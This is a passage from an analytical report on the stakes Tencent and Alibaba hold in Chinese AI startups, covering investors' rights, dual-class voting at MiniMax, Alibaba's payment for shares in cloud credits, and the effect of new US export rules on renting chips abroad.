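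Tencent's stake in DeepSeek may be a form of insurance. If DeepSeek stopped releasing its weights and charged more for its models, Tencent's costs would rise, but its stake might become more valuable. The protection would be limited because Tencent, like the other commercial investors, accepted non-voting shares and could not stop such a change. This is an inference from Tencent's position, and its executives may have had other reasons for investing.

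Tencent soon had another reason to value outside models. On November 16, the United States began requiring licenses for overseas data centers to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing. Lau said the rule would affect Hunyuan's training and that the next version might take longer. If it does, WorkBuddy may need to rely on outside models for longer, although Lau also said the rule had set back everyone in China. Tencent's autumn investment came before the rule, so the rule cannot have motivated it.

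Tencent also needed DeepSeek's agreement to invest. iFeng, citing people involved in the deal, reports that Liang Wenfeng largely chose the first-round investors himself. One investor who wanted to put in 3 billion yuan went through a personal contact and received only an email address for submitting documents. 象先志 argues that DeepSeek wanted allies who could offer more than money, and that Tencent's access to consumers would be useful if DeepSeek wanted to reach them. If so, Tencent's products helped it get into the round.

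Tencent also took a more prominent role than it usually had with the tigers. Its 10 billion yuan was the largest outside contribution to DeepSeek's first round, twice that of the battery maker CATL and more than three times the 3 billion each from JD.com and the games company NetEase. *DeepSeek融资510亿估值4000亿* (斜阳云飘, 2026) lists these amounts.

### Return and influence

Alibaba's stakes are larger than Tencent's and more closely tied to its cloud business. Tencent has more to gain from using good models in its own products than from startups' spending on computing. Liu and Guan likewise describe Alibaba as funding startups to extend its cloud services, and Tencent as offering developers access to its social apps.

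This difference may be shrinking. Tencent's cloud revenue grew 35% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 21% in the second, and the company is now renting more of its computing power to outside customers. It could eventually want the startups as cloud customers for the same reasons Alibaba does.

Some observers think Tencent invests mainly for financial return. Its small stakes, its exits from JD and Meituan, and its lack of votes at DeepSeek support this view. Its returns have also been good. If later rounds diluted its MiniMax stake to 2.5% and Tencent sold nothing, the shares were worth roughly $550 million in July 2026, nearly fourteen times what it paid. That estimate uses the value of MiniMax implied by Yicai's figure for Alibaba's holding. Tencent's first DeepSeek investment had gained almost 3 billion yuan on paper by the autumn, if the June round valued the company at 400 billion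 yuan and the next one started from 510 billion.

Tencent's reported profits do not reliably reflect such gains. In the second quarter it recorded a loss of 10 billion yuan on its share of the results of associates and joint ventures, mainly because one unlisted company had become more valuable. That company, which Tencent did not name, counted its redeemable preferred shares as a debt to investors, and the debt grew with the company's valuation.

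But financial return alone does not explain Tencent's stakes in AI startups. At the end of September, its listed investments were worth 505 billion yuan and its unlisted ones had a book value of 397 billion. Even a fourteenfold gain on MiniMax adds less than half a percent to the combined total. DeepSeek is a much larger commitment, and Tencent agreed not to sell its first-round shares for five years. It made the second investment after heavy spending on computing had taken it from net cash of 147 billion yuan in March to net debt of about 14 billion by the end of September. A purely financial investor in that position might have kept the money or bought something easier to sell.

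Tencent's earlier stakes also served its business. Backing JD and Meituan brought services to WeChat and strengthened Alibaba's competitors. Stakes in AI startups could also bring services to WeChat, but they are less useful for competing with Alibaba, which owns shares in most of the same startups.

The evidence suggests that Tencent wants both profits and useful suppliers, and sees little need for control. It probably has more influence over the startups as a customer than as a shareholder. It can decide which models WorkBuddy offers and how much of their use it pays for, and it would keep that power if it sold all its shares.

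## The rights attached to the shares

A platform that owns a tenth of a startup may be able to block its sale or may have no say in anything, depending on the contracts investors sign when they buy their shares. Most of these contracts are private, but Hong Kong requires companies to describe them before listing. More is therefore known about investors' rights in MiniMax, which went public there in January 2026, than in Moonshot or DeepSeek.

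### What investors usually get

Investors often receive the right to appoint a director. Chen Yingjie, the head of Alibaba's strategic investment department, is a non-executive director of MiniMax, according to Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. Liu Wei of the game studio miHoYo has also sat on the board since 2023, although miHoYo's stake is less than half the size of Alibaba's. A single director cannot outvote the others and has a duty to act for the company, not the investor. A platform with its own models may value what the director learns about a competitor more than the vote, so boards often ask directors to stay out of discussions that involve their employers.

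Investors may also negotiate a veto over a list of major decisions, such as selling the company or issuing shares that would be repaid before theirs. A veto only blocks decisions, so a platform could use it to stop a startup's sale to a rival, but not to make the startup drop a product or train a particular model. MiniMax did not mention vetoes when it described its investors' rights, though it made clear that the description was incomplete.

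A pre-emptive right, or first refusal on new shares, lets an investor avoid dilution by buying a proportional part of each new round. Alibaba and Tencent both had this right at MiniMax but do not seem to have used it in August 2025. In that round MiniMax sold new investors about 9.2% of the company for $390 million. Alibaba had owned 15.04%, so the dilution formula gives its new stake if it bought nothing:

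15.04% × (1 − 0.092) = 13.66%

That is exactly what Alibaba owned afterward. Tencent's stake fell in the same proportion, from 2.84% to 2.58%. Keeping their old percentages would have cost Alibaba about $59 million and Tencent about $11 million, small amounts for either company. Their stakes followed the same pattern in the previous round, which MiniMax agreed in December 2024. The two companies may have wanted no more shares at those prices or given up their allocations to make room for others.

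MiniMax's investors also had a right of first refusal over existing shares. If another shareholder wanted to sell, the investors could buy the shares before an outsider did, which could help a platform keep a competitor from buying in. A right of co-sale let them sell their own shares alongside the seller on the same terms.

MiniMax raised about $1.56 billion before its listing. If all of its preferred shares carried a simple right to be repaid their purchase price first, a buyer would have had to pay more than that amount before the founders and employees received anything.

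A redemption right lets investors make the company or its founder buy back their shares. Chinese investors commonly ask for this right in case a startup fails to list by a set date. A startup that has spent the money cannot easily return it, so investors can use the threat of redemption to bargain for better terms. Contracts can also give earlier investors a say over a founder's next company, which was an issue in Moonshot's 2024 dispute.

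### Redemption rights in the accounts

International accounting rules generally treat shares as debt if the company may have to buy them back for cash. This debt often grows as the company's valuation rises, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it has spent nothing. This happened at the unlisted company behind Tencent's second-quarter loss.

MiniMax sold its first preferred shares for $1.69 each in 2021 and its last for $15.14 in August 2025. If it valued the early shares at the later price, each would have added about $13.45 to its recorded losses. Actual valuations are more complicated because each series has its own rights, but an increase in the shares' value still adds to recorded losses.

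The effect can be large. MiniMax reported losses of about $1.32 billion between the start of 2022 and September 2025, but by December 2025 it had used only about 30% of the money it had raised, or some $470 million. Most of the $850 million difference was probably the rising value of the preferred shares, though unpaid bills and shares granted to employees may account for some of it. MiniMax also reported that its debts exceeded its assets, although it still had more than $1 billion of its investors' money.

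Lei Diwang's *MiniMax receives IPO guidance* (2026) gives an annual loss of $250 million, less than half the $512 million that MiniMax reported for the first nine months of 2025 alone. MiniMax could not have earned back the difference in the remaining three months, because its revenue for the whole year was only about $80 million. The lower figure almost certainly excludes the change in the preferred shares' value, so it better reflects the cost of running the business.

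The debt disappears when a company lists and the preferred shares become ordinary ones, but it can rise sharply just before that. MiniMax offered its shares to the public for up to HK$165, or about $21. At that price, its 171 million preferred shares were worth about $1 billion more than at the August price. The conversion cost MiniMax no cash, and its investors gave up the right to demand their money back.

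### The January 2026 listings

Zhipu's shares closed 12.4% higher on their first day of trading, which valued the company at HK$57.5 billion ($7.4 billion), according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. Investors in Hong Kong applied for more than a thousand times the number of shares set aside for them. Eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before an offering opens, bought just under HK$3 billion of the HK$4.3 billion of shares on sale.

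Caixin's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026) reports that MiniMax offered about 25.4 million new shares and hoped to raise up to HK$4.2 billion ($540 million). Zhipu sold about 8.5% of its shares and MiniMax about 8.3%, so a platform that bought no shares in either offering kept more than 90% of its previous percentage stake.

The listings changed the platforms' rights much more than their percentage stakes. Hong Kong does not let early investors keep special rights after a listing, so MiniMax's investors lost theirs when trading began. They had suspended their redemption rights in June 2025, just before MiniMax first applied to list, but kept their other special rights until the listing. This arrangement protects investors if a listing fails, because suspended rights can be set to resume, unlike rights they have given up.

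The same rule applied to Zhipu, whose early investors now have the ordinary rights of shareholders in a listed company. It should also apply to Moonshot, which filed its listing application in September 2026. If Alibaba has a redemption right in Moonshot, that right should already be suspended, but Alibaba's other special rights can continue until Moonshot lists. StepFun has put its listing on hold, so its investors may be able to keep or revive their rights, though the terms are not public.

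After a listing, a platform also has less power to stop dilution. According to MiniMax's listing document, its shareholders gave the directors advance permission to issue new shares equal to up to 20% of the total after the listing. Alibaba could no longer insist on buying a proportionate part of them. If the directors issued the full amount and Alibaba bought none, its stake would fall from about 12.5% to 10.4%. Alibaba could still buy shares on the market, and it did buy more in 2026.

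In return, the platforms can sell their shares. Hong Kong expected MiniMax's larger early investors, including Alibaba and Tencent, to keep at least half of their combined holdings for six months. It required miHoYo and the venture capital firm IDG to wait a year before selling. The two founders who hold shares with extra votes, Yan Junjie and Yun Yeyi, had to wait up to two years.

### How the founders kept their votes

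MiniMax has two classes of ordinary shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, while the founders' Class B shares carry ten. Preferred shares also carried one vote each before the listing and became Class A shares when trading began.

Alibaba held 38.2 million of MiniMax's 280 million shares, or 13.66%, but only 3.64% of the votes, because the Class B shares brought the total number of votes to about 1.05 billion. The table's post-listing figures are estimates based on the planned offering and leave out shares that investors bought in the offering or later.

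| Holder | Shares before listing | Votes before listing | Shares after listing | Votes after listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan Junjie's companies | 28.3% | 74.9% | 25.9% | 72.1% |
| Yun Yeyi's company | 2.5% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Alibaba | 13.7% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| miHoYo | 6.4% | 1.7% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Tencent | 2.6% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 0.7% |

One of Yan's companies converted 5 million Class B shares to Class A, which slightly raised Alibaba's share of the votes even as its share of the company fell. Yan still had well over half of the votes. Lei Diwang reports that Yan's main holding company owned 19.96% of MiniMax's shares in June 2026. If the number of Class B shares had not changed since the listing, that company alone had about 60% of the votes.

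MiniMax's controlling shareholders are Yan and his holding companies, according to its listing document. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* mistakenly describes Alibaba, miHoYo, IDG and Tencent as the controlling shareholders. Together, those four had about a quarter of the shares and less than 7% of the votes before the listing.

The extra votes do not apply to everything. Hong Kong requires one vote per share on five matters:

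- changing the company's constitution
- changing the rights of a class of shares
- appointing or removing independent directors
- appointing or removing the auditor
- voluntarily winding up the company

On these questions, Alibaba's vote is more than three times as large as usual. Alibaba still cannot change the company's constitution without the founders' support, because Hong Kong requires a three-quarters majority and the founders hold about 28% of the shares.

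Chen is not an independent director, so the one-vote rule does not protect Alibaba's place on the board. Alibaba's contractual right to appoint a director ended with the listing, and Yan has enough votes to decide who fills an ordinary seat. Unless the companies have made another agreement, Alibaba needs Yan's support to keep a representative on the board. MiniMax said that Alibaba took no part in its daily management. It had a reason to stress this because it wanted the exchange to count Alibaba as an independent investor, but the voting figures are consistent with the statement.

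Class B shares lose their extra votes if the founder who owns them dies, leaves the board or transfers them to someone else. A platform could therefore gain influence when a founder leaves, without buying more shares.

Zhipu appears to have no shares with extra voting rights. Hong Kong requires companies with such shares to print a warning below their name, and MiniMax's offering notice includes one. Zhipu's prospectus, issued under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, describes it in that place only as a Chinese joint stock company. Founders of such a company have to keep control through the shares they own or manage, or through agreements with other shareholders to vote together.

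Alibaba's stake of roughly 3% in Zhipu should carry about 3% of the votes, nearly as many as its much larger stake in MiniMax. Zhipu's planned Shanghai listing would dilute that only slightly, because the 15 billion yuan the company hoped to raise was equal to a little over 2% of its mid-June stock market value of $95 billion.

### DeepSeek's first round

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave outside investors much weaker rights. Tencent and the other commercial investors in the June 2026 round reportedly accepted shares that carry no votes and cannot be sold for five years, while a state-backed fund did receive votes. Chinese law allows a limited liability company's articles to distribute votes out of proportion to shareholdings.

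The ownership records suggest that Liang's control of DeepSeek was never really in doubt. Outsiders held only about 8.8% of the company after the round, so they could not have outvoted him even with full voting rights. Liang contributed about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised, which *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) presents as his way of staying in charge. But if outsiders had supplied the whole amount at the same price, their stake would still have been only about 14%.

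The condition may have mattered more for the future. By law, major changes at such a company, including issuing new shares, require a two-thirds majority. Investors who gained votes in successive rounds could eventually block these changes together, but without votes they cannot, however many shares they buy.

The ban on selling removes another source of pressure, because an unhappy shareholder can usually threaten to sell to someone the founder dislikes or push for an early listing to get out. If the five years began with the investment, Tencent could not sell its first shares until mid-2031, even if DeepSeek listed in Shanghai much earlier. Jiang reports that Liang told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek was interested only in work that made its models more intelligent. They therefore knew before investing that quick profits were not his priority.

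### Tencent's share of DeepSeek

Most of the outside money in the first round went through a Hangzhou partnership. In July, the STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported from company records that this partnership held 8.52% of DeepSeek and that Tencent held just over 33% of the partnership through two vehicles. Multiplying the two gives Tencent's look-through stake:

33% × 8.52% = 2.8%

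In the second round, DeepSeek's registered capital rose from about 16.45 million to 19.9 million yuan, which diluted the first stake. Adding the roughly 1.7% that Tencent gained through that round's partnership gives its total:

first stake after dilution: 2.8% × (16.45 ÷ 19.9) = 2.3%

second stake: 1.7%

total: 4.0%

A 4% stake is worth about 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) at the second round's post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. Tencent paid about 20 billion yuan.

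The company's value in the first round is less certain. A source told Jiang that it was about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion) after the investment, while Dina, citing Reuters, gives a range of $52 billion to $59 billion. The two ends of that range differ by about the size of the round, so the lower figure could be the pre-money valuation and the higher one the post-money valuation.

The ownership records fit the lower figure better. Tencent's reported investment of 10 billion yuan bought about 2.8% of the company, which implies a value of around 355 billion yuan, or $52 billion. At 400 billion yuan, the same money would have bought 2.5%. If the records and the reported amount are right, Tencent's paper gain on its first shares before the second round was more than 4 billion yuan, rather than the almost 3 billion implied by the higher valuation.

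Liang's own contribution may explain part of the difference. Subtracting the outside investors' shares from DeepSeek's registered capital in July leaves almost exactly 15 million yuan, a round number that was probably the total before they invested. If so, Liang received no new shares for his 20 billion yuan in the same filing. He may have put the money in earlier, or without taking new shares.

It is also unclear whether investors in the second round accepted the same restrictions. Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek has not disclosed the details of the investment. Ownership records do not show every private agreement. Strong demand would have helped Liang keep the earlier terms, since DeepSeek had reportedly doubled its original fundraising target of 50 billion yuan. But the new investors were supplying more money than the first group, and they included large state companies that might have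 asked for voting rights.

Even if every share from the second round carried a vote, those investors would not control DeepSeek. Outsiders from both rounds together own about 25%, less than the one-third needed to block major changes. Tencent would hold voting shares equal to at most about 1.7% of the company. Because it invests through a partnership, it might not be able to decide how those shares are voted.

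### Percentage and influence

A larger stake earns a platform more when a startup becomes more valuable, but it doesn't reliably give the platform more control over the startup. Alibaba owned more than twice as much of MiniMax as miHoYo did, yet both had a director and neither could outvote Yan. Tencent's stake in DeepSeek is worth several billion dollars but may carry no votes.

Contracts can also give a small shareholder more power than its votes alone. A shareholder with a veto over new shares can delay fundraising when a startup urgently needs money, and one with a redemption right can threaten a startup that is short of cash by requiring it to buy back shares. Competition authorities may therefore consider vetoes as well as the size of a stake when deciding who controls a company. The platforms' stakes in private startups such as Moonshot could carry rights like these, but only the parties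 to the contracts can say how strong any such rights are.

These rights would have been strongest when the startups were young and had few other sources of money. Zhipu and MiniMax can now sell shares to the public, and DeepSeek has had more willing investors than it needed. The platforms' shares give them little power to direct these three companies. In DeepSeek's first round, the national AI fund bought only 0.28% of the company, a tenth of what Tencent bought, but it appears to be the investor that received votes.

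## Paying for shares with cloud computing credits

Alibaba's shares gave it little direct control over the startups, but it also supplied much of their computing. It linked its investments to its cloud business by paying for some of the shares with credits, which are prepaid time on its own cloud. Credits made up almost half of the price of its Moonshot shares.

### How credits turn into revenue

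Alibaba led a $1 billion funding round for Moonshot and contributed $800 million of it, according to a May 2024 Financial Times report (available from Futu as *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*). Two people familiar with the deal said that just under half of Alibaba's contribution was cloud computing credits. Alibaba declined to comment. The description of the investment in its annual report gives only the total of $0.8 billion and does not mention credits.

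A deal of this kind has four steps:

1. The investor and the startup agree on a price for the shares and on how much of it the investor will pay in credits.
2. The startup issues all of the shares. In return it gets cash for one part of the price and the right to use the investor's cloud for the other.
3. The startup trains and runs its models on that cloud, which uses up the credits.
4. The investor's cloud business records the computing as revenue, as it would for any other customer.

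Alibaba did not give the startups the money behind the credits. One person told the Financial Times that the money stayed in an escrow account, where a third party normally holds money until it is due, and that Alibaba could count it as incoming revenue. Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, transferred cash to the startups they backed, which agreed to spend it on the investor's cloud.

The escrow account does not determine when Alibaba recorded the revenue. Alibaba follows American accounting rules, under which a company paid in advance normally records revenue only as it provides the service. Alibaba should therefore have recorded the revenue gradually, as Moonshot used the credits, and not all at once in February 2024. Neither company appears to have published how long Moonshot took to use them.

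Alibaba also offered credits to Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, but the split between cash and credits in those deals is unknown. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, oversaw all four investments. He had also taken direct control of the cloud business in late 2023, after Alibaba canceled plans to list it separately, blaming American chip restrictions. He was therefore responsible for both choosing the startups and finding customers for the cloud business.

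### What the shares really cost

Credits cost an investor less than their face value, because a cloud company sells computing for more than it costs to provide. Let I be the agreed investment, c the share of it paid in credits and m the cloud's gross margin, which is the part of its revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. The real cost is then:

real cost = I(1 − c) + I × c × (1 − m)

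The first term is the cash and the second is the cost of providing the computing. The formula simplifies to I × (1 − c × m).

For Moonshot, I is $800 million. Suppose c is 45%, which fits "just under half", and m is 40%. Both values are illustrative, and the value for m is only a guess.

cash: $800 million × 0.55 = $440 million

cost of the credits: $800 million × 0.45 × 0.60 = $216 million

real cost: $656 million

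Alibaba would have paid $656 million for shares with a price of $800 million, a discount of 18%. The remaining $144 million is the gross profit that its cloud business makes on the computing. The discount depends heavily on the margin:

| Illustrative gross margin | Real cost of the $800 million investment | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $728 million | 9% |
| 40% | $656 million | 18% |
| 60% | $584 million | 27% |

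Even this range may be too narrow, because the true cost depends on what Alibaba would otherwise have done with the chips. If the chips would have sat idle, Alibaba gave up little more than the electricity to run them, and the investment cost not much more than the $440 million in cash. If another customer would have paid full price for the same hours, Alibaba gave up $360 million in sales and got no discount.

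There is some evidence for each case. Advanced chips were scarce in 2024, so other customers probably wanted them. But according to the Futu article, Alibaba wanted to earn money from its Nvidia chips before the next generation, which it could not buy, made them less valuable. It had bought large numbers of the A800 and H800, versions Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, before the United States restricted those as well.

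### Valuations and growth figures

A funding round's headline valuation counts a dollar of credits as a dollar of cash. On that basis, Alibaba's investment valued Moonshot at $2.2 billion. The valuation would be $1.8 billion if it were based on the illustrative real cost of $656 million.

That lower figure is what the deal cost Alibaba, but the credits may have been worth more or less to Moonshot. If another supplier would have provided the same computing for $300 million, Moonshot received the equivalent of $740 million, which implies a valuation of about $2.1 billion. The credits may have been worth more than their face value if no other supplier could provide the computing, in which case the headline valuation was too low. Investors who paid only cash in later rounds could not easily tell what the credits had been worth to Moonshot.

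Credits can also make a cloud business appear to grow faster. Moonshot is not an Alibaba subsidiary, so its spending counts as revenue from an outside customer even when Alibaba provided the credits. The effect is largest when growth is slow, and Alibaba's cloud business had averaged single-digit growth since 2022. In another illustrative example, a cloud business's annual revenue grows by 5%, from $15 billion to $15.75 billion, and $360 million of the increase comes from credits. Without them, revenue would have grown by only 2.6%, so credits worth about 2% of revenue account for almost half of the growth.

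The effect on Alibaba's cloud revenue was much smaller by 2026. Moonshot and MiniMax together spent about $275 million on Alibaba Cloud in the first half of the year, or 2.4% of six months of cloud revenue at the most recent annual rate. Even if all of that spending had been new, it could explain only a little of the growth in cloud revenue, which Alibaba put at 40% earlier in the year. Yicai reported that cloud revenue from outside customers grew 64% in the quarter to September.

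Startups may have contributed more to this growth early on. Alibaba's revenue from AI products at least doubled from a year before in each of the thirteen quarters through the September quarter. Alibaba invested in Zhipu in the first of those quarters. AI revenue was presumably small then, so a few startups spending credits could have raised it a great deal.

### Circular revenue and scarce chips

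One objection to these deals is that the revenue is circular, because Alibaba gives a startup the means to buy its computing, then reports the purchase as cloud revenue. However, Moonshot would have needed the computing whoever paid. It was still a large customer two years after the deal, spending more than $200 million in the first half of 2026, over half the face value of the original credits. It evidently kept buying after the credits ran out, although it still relied on investors' money to pay its bills.

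Another objection is that credits tie a startup to one supplier. The startup cannot spend them on a cheaper cloud or on salaries, and its engineers adapt their software to the supplier's cluster. The Futu article cites a person familiar with the deals, who thought that relying on domestic internet companies for funding also weakened the startups' position in negotiating cloud prices.

One argument for paying in credits is that cash would not have bought the computing power the startups needed. "Providing compute is actually more valuable than cash," a Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times, adding that Alibaba had a cluster of 10,000 advanced chips and that access to such a cluster was very hard to get. Training a large model requires thousands of chips working together in one place, so a startup could not rent a few from each of many small suppliers.

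Credits from a company that had stocked up on chips early gave a startup a supply of computing power that its competitors might not be able to match. This is a good explanation of why Moonshot accepted credits, but it does not answer the worry about dependence, because the chip shortage that made credits valuable also made it difficult to leave Alibaba. An American startup that dislikes its cloud company's prices can look for another supplier or buy chips itself. The export rules leave a Chinese startup with few such options, because they also made it hard for new suppliers to enter the market.

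### What MiniMax paid Alibaba Cloud

MiniMax's computing costs are easier to follow than Moonshot's because MiniMax is a listed company. Hong Kong treats a shareholder with 10% or more as a connected person and requires listed companies to disclose significant business with such shareholders. Alibaba held about 11.36% of MiniMax in August 2026, according to MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). The table shows payments in both directions because Alibaba also pays to use MiniMax's models. The last three rows are the maximum amounts the two companies agreed on in August 2026.

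| Period | MiniMax to Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba to MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.1 million | $41,000 |
| 2024 | $10.0 million | $33,000 |
| 2025 | $75.9 million | $341,000 |
| First half of 2026 | $75.6 million | $502,000 |
| 2026 (maximum) | $300 million | $7.5 million |
| 2027 (maximum) | $400 million | $22 million |
| 2028 (maximum) | $500 million | $33 million |

In 2025, MiniMax paid Alibaba Cloud almost as much as the roughly $80 million it earned from all its customers. It paid about $165 million in total from 2023 to mid-2026, roughly two-fifths of the 2.9 billion yuan that, by Yicai's count, Alibaba had invested in MiniMax.

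MiniMax had been a customer of Alibaba's cloud since 2022, before Alibaba owned any shares. Alibaba invested in March 2024, but MiniMax spent only $10 million on Alibaba's cloud that year and the large increase came in 2025, so the timing does not suggest that the investment quickly came back as revenue. MiniMax says it compared several cloud suppliers and gave Alibaba a larger share of its business because of price, technical compatibility and reliability.

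MiniMax buys computing from several suppliers, including Alibaba Cloud, which it paid roughly $58 million in the first nine months of 2025. Its payments to Alibaba in 2025 equaled 30% of its research and development spending of $252.8 million. MiniMax expects most of its future research spending to go to cloud services. If most of it already did in 2025, MiniMax's total cloud bill was more than $126 million and Alibaba received less than 60% of it.

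The maximum for 2026 had been $115 million, and MiniMax used about two-thirds of it in six months. The new figure reflects money that MiniMax raised in July by selling shares and convertible bonds. It plans to spend $1.62 billion of the proceeds on computing infrastructure and research by the end of 2027, or about $92.6 million a month. Suppose 30% of this also goes to Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax's existing spending continues at the same rate:

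existing spending: 2 × $75.6 million = $151 million

new spending: 5.5 months × $92.6 million × 30% = $153 million

total for 2026: $304 million

That is almost exactly the new maximum of $300 million. Over the whole period, the same 30% would bring Alibaba Cloud nearly $490 million, more than Alibaba has invested in MiniMax. Most of that money would come from other investors, so Alibaba could profit as a supplier without investing more. However, MiniMax does not have to spend the maximum amounts.

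As a listed company, MiniMax also has some protection against overpaying. It says it pays Alibaba Cloud's standard rates, which are comparable to those of other suppliers, and its staff compare new prices with those of at least two independent companies. Shareholders independent of Alibaba had to approve the higher limits. Moonshot's other shareholders may have negotiated similar protections, but stock exchange rules do not guarantee them while the company is private.

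Zhipu's payments to Alibaba Cloud are harder to trace. Alibaba owns only about 3% of Zhipu, below the 10% threshold, so Zhipu does not have to make the same disclosures about it. Alibaba paid for part of that stake with cloud computing credits, so Zhipu was probably a customer at least until it used them up. Some customers run Zhipu's models on their own machines, but Zhipu still has to obtain the computing power to train the models.

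### Moonshot's 20,000 chips

Moonshot was no longer short of cash after raising more than $3.5 billion in its Series F round, but it still went to Alibaba for computing power. The cluster in their August 2026 agreement has about 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to Sina, and provides a considerable part of the computing power used for the Kimi models.

Sina does not report the price or whether Moonshot pays in cash, shares or remaining credits. At an assumed rate of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost about $350 million a year, which Moonshot's new funding could cover for a decade. Moonshot therefore had no obvious financial need for credits in 2026, and it depended on Alibaba mainly because chips were scarce.

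The agreement also gives Alibaba influence that its shares do not, because withdrawing much of the startup's computing could force it to delay a model. There is no evidence that Alibaba has threatened this, and the contract may prevent it. Such a threat would reduce the value of Alibaba's shares in the startup and alarm its other cloud customers.

### The search for other suppliers

Moonshot has several ways to reduce this dependence, but most of them help more with running Kimi than with training it. Both Alibaba Cloud and Huawei's Ascend chips supported Kimi K3 from the day Moonshot released its weights in July, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026). Huawei therefore offers an alternative to both Nvidia's chips and Alibaba's cloud, though chips that can run a finished model are not necessarily good enough to train the next one.

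Alibaba has its own alternative to Nvidia's chips. On August 12 it began renting out groups of 64 Zhenwu M890 chips, designed by its subsidiary T-Head, and it was already using them to serve Kimi K3, according to Yicai's *阿里云灵骏真武M890超节点实例正式上线，首发乌兰察布* (2026). Each chip has 144 gigabytes of memory, according to Zhong's *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型* (2026). At one byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes, so holding them requires at least 20 chips. A group of 64 has room for the model and the data it produces while answering users.

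Zhong also reports that T-Head has delivered more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips of all kinds, and Alibaba says over 60% of T-Head's computing capacity serves outside customers. These chips make Alibaba less dependent on Nvidia. They also increase the supply of computing available to Moonshot, but Alibaba is still the supplier.

Moonshot may also have rented chips from a much smaller company in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents that Bloomberg obtained. They show an August deal for 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which the export rules also cover. Moonshot disputes the documents, saying that it took no part in the financing and has no business relationship with the servers' owner, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor.

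If the documents are accurate, the price shows how scarce such chips are. The rental was worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was 350% above the American rate, so the same rental would have cost about $14 million in the United States. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips, so the deal covered only about 256 chips, compared with 20,000 in the Alibaba cluster. Small suppliers with expensive chips of uncertain origin could not easily replace Alibaba.

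Renting chips abroad looked more promising. In early November, Moonshot was reportedly seeking access to Nvidia chips in Europe through neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). American law did not yet stop cloud companies outside China from renting advanced chips to Chinese customers. Moonshot mainly wanted capacity to run its models but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

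### The American rule on remote access

The United States closed much of this route within two weeks. On November 15 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Its stated purpose was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19.

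An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the government defines this. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equal to roughly 760 of them:

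12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A cluster of 20,000 H100s would be about 26 times the limit. The rule still allows some smaller rentals, which could help a startup serve foreign users, but 760 H100s are far too few to train a model like K3 in a reasonable time. A company also cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centers, because the rule counts them together.

The rule also affects chips that are already abroad. A data center that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit may need a license even if it bought its chips for another purpose. Those that started before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or risk losing access to future exports. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now require a license, though the government made an exception for American companies there.

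Moonshot felt the effects immediately, giving up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal was smaller than Moonshot's half-year spending on Alibaba Cloud, but it would have given Moonshot newer chips from a supplier outside China. Moonshot's European plans would face the same limit because the rule on remote access applies worldwide.

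The rule could help or hurt Alibaba. It leaves Chinese startups with fewer suppliers abroad, which makes any advanced chips that Alibaba already holds in China more valuable. But Alibaba is also a Chinese company, and it has kept Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If the cluster it rents to Moonshot is there, the two companies may need a license to keep using it. Inside China, the rule raises demand for both Alibaba's Zhenwu chips and Huawei's chips. A startup that learned to train its models on Huawei's hardware could leave Alibaba without needing American permission.

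## Moonshot's funding rounds and the 2024 arbitration

Investors valued Moonshot at $4.3 billion in December 2025 and at about $50 billion ten months later. The increase helped Moonshot pay for its computing and prepare a stock market listing. It also increased the amount of money at stake in a dispute over how Yang Zhilin had founded the company. Investors in his previous startup had taken that dispute to arbitration in 2024.

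### Rounds and valuations

In the table, "unclear" means that reports do not establish whether the valuation includes the new money.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Basis | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No reliable total | About $300 million | Unclear | Venture capital firms |
| February 2024 | Over $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Post-money | Alibaba, HongShan, Meituan, Xiaohongshu |
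| August 2024 (Series B) | Over $300 million | About $3.3 billion | Post-money | Tencent, Gaorong Capital, Alibaba |
| December 2025 (Series C) | $500 million | $4.3 billion | Unclear | IDG, Alibaba, Tencent, Wang Huiwen |
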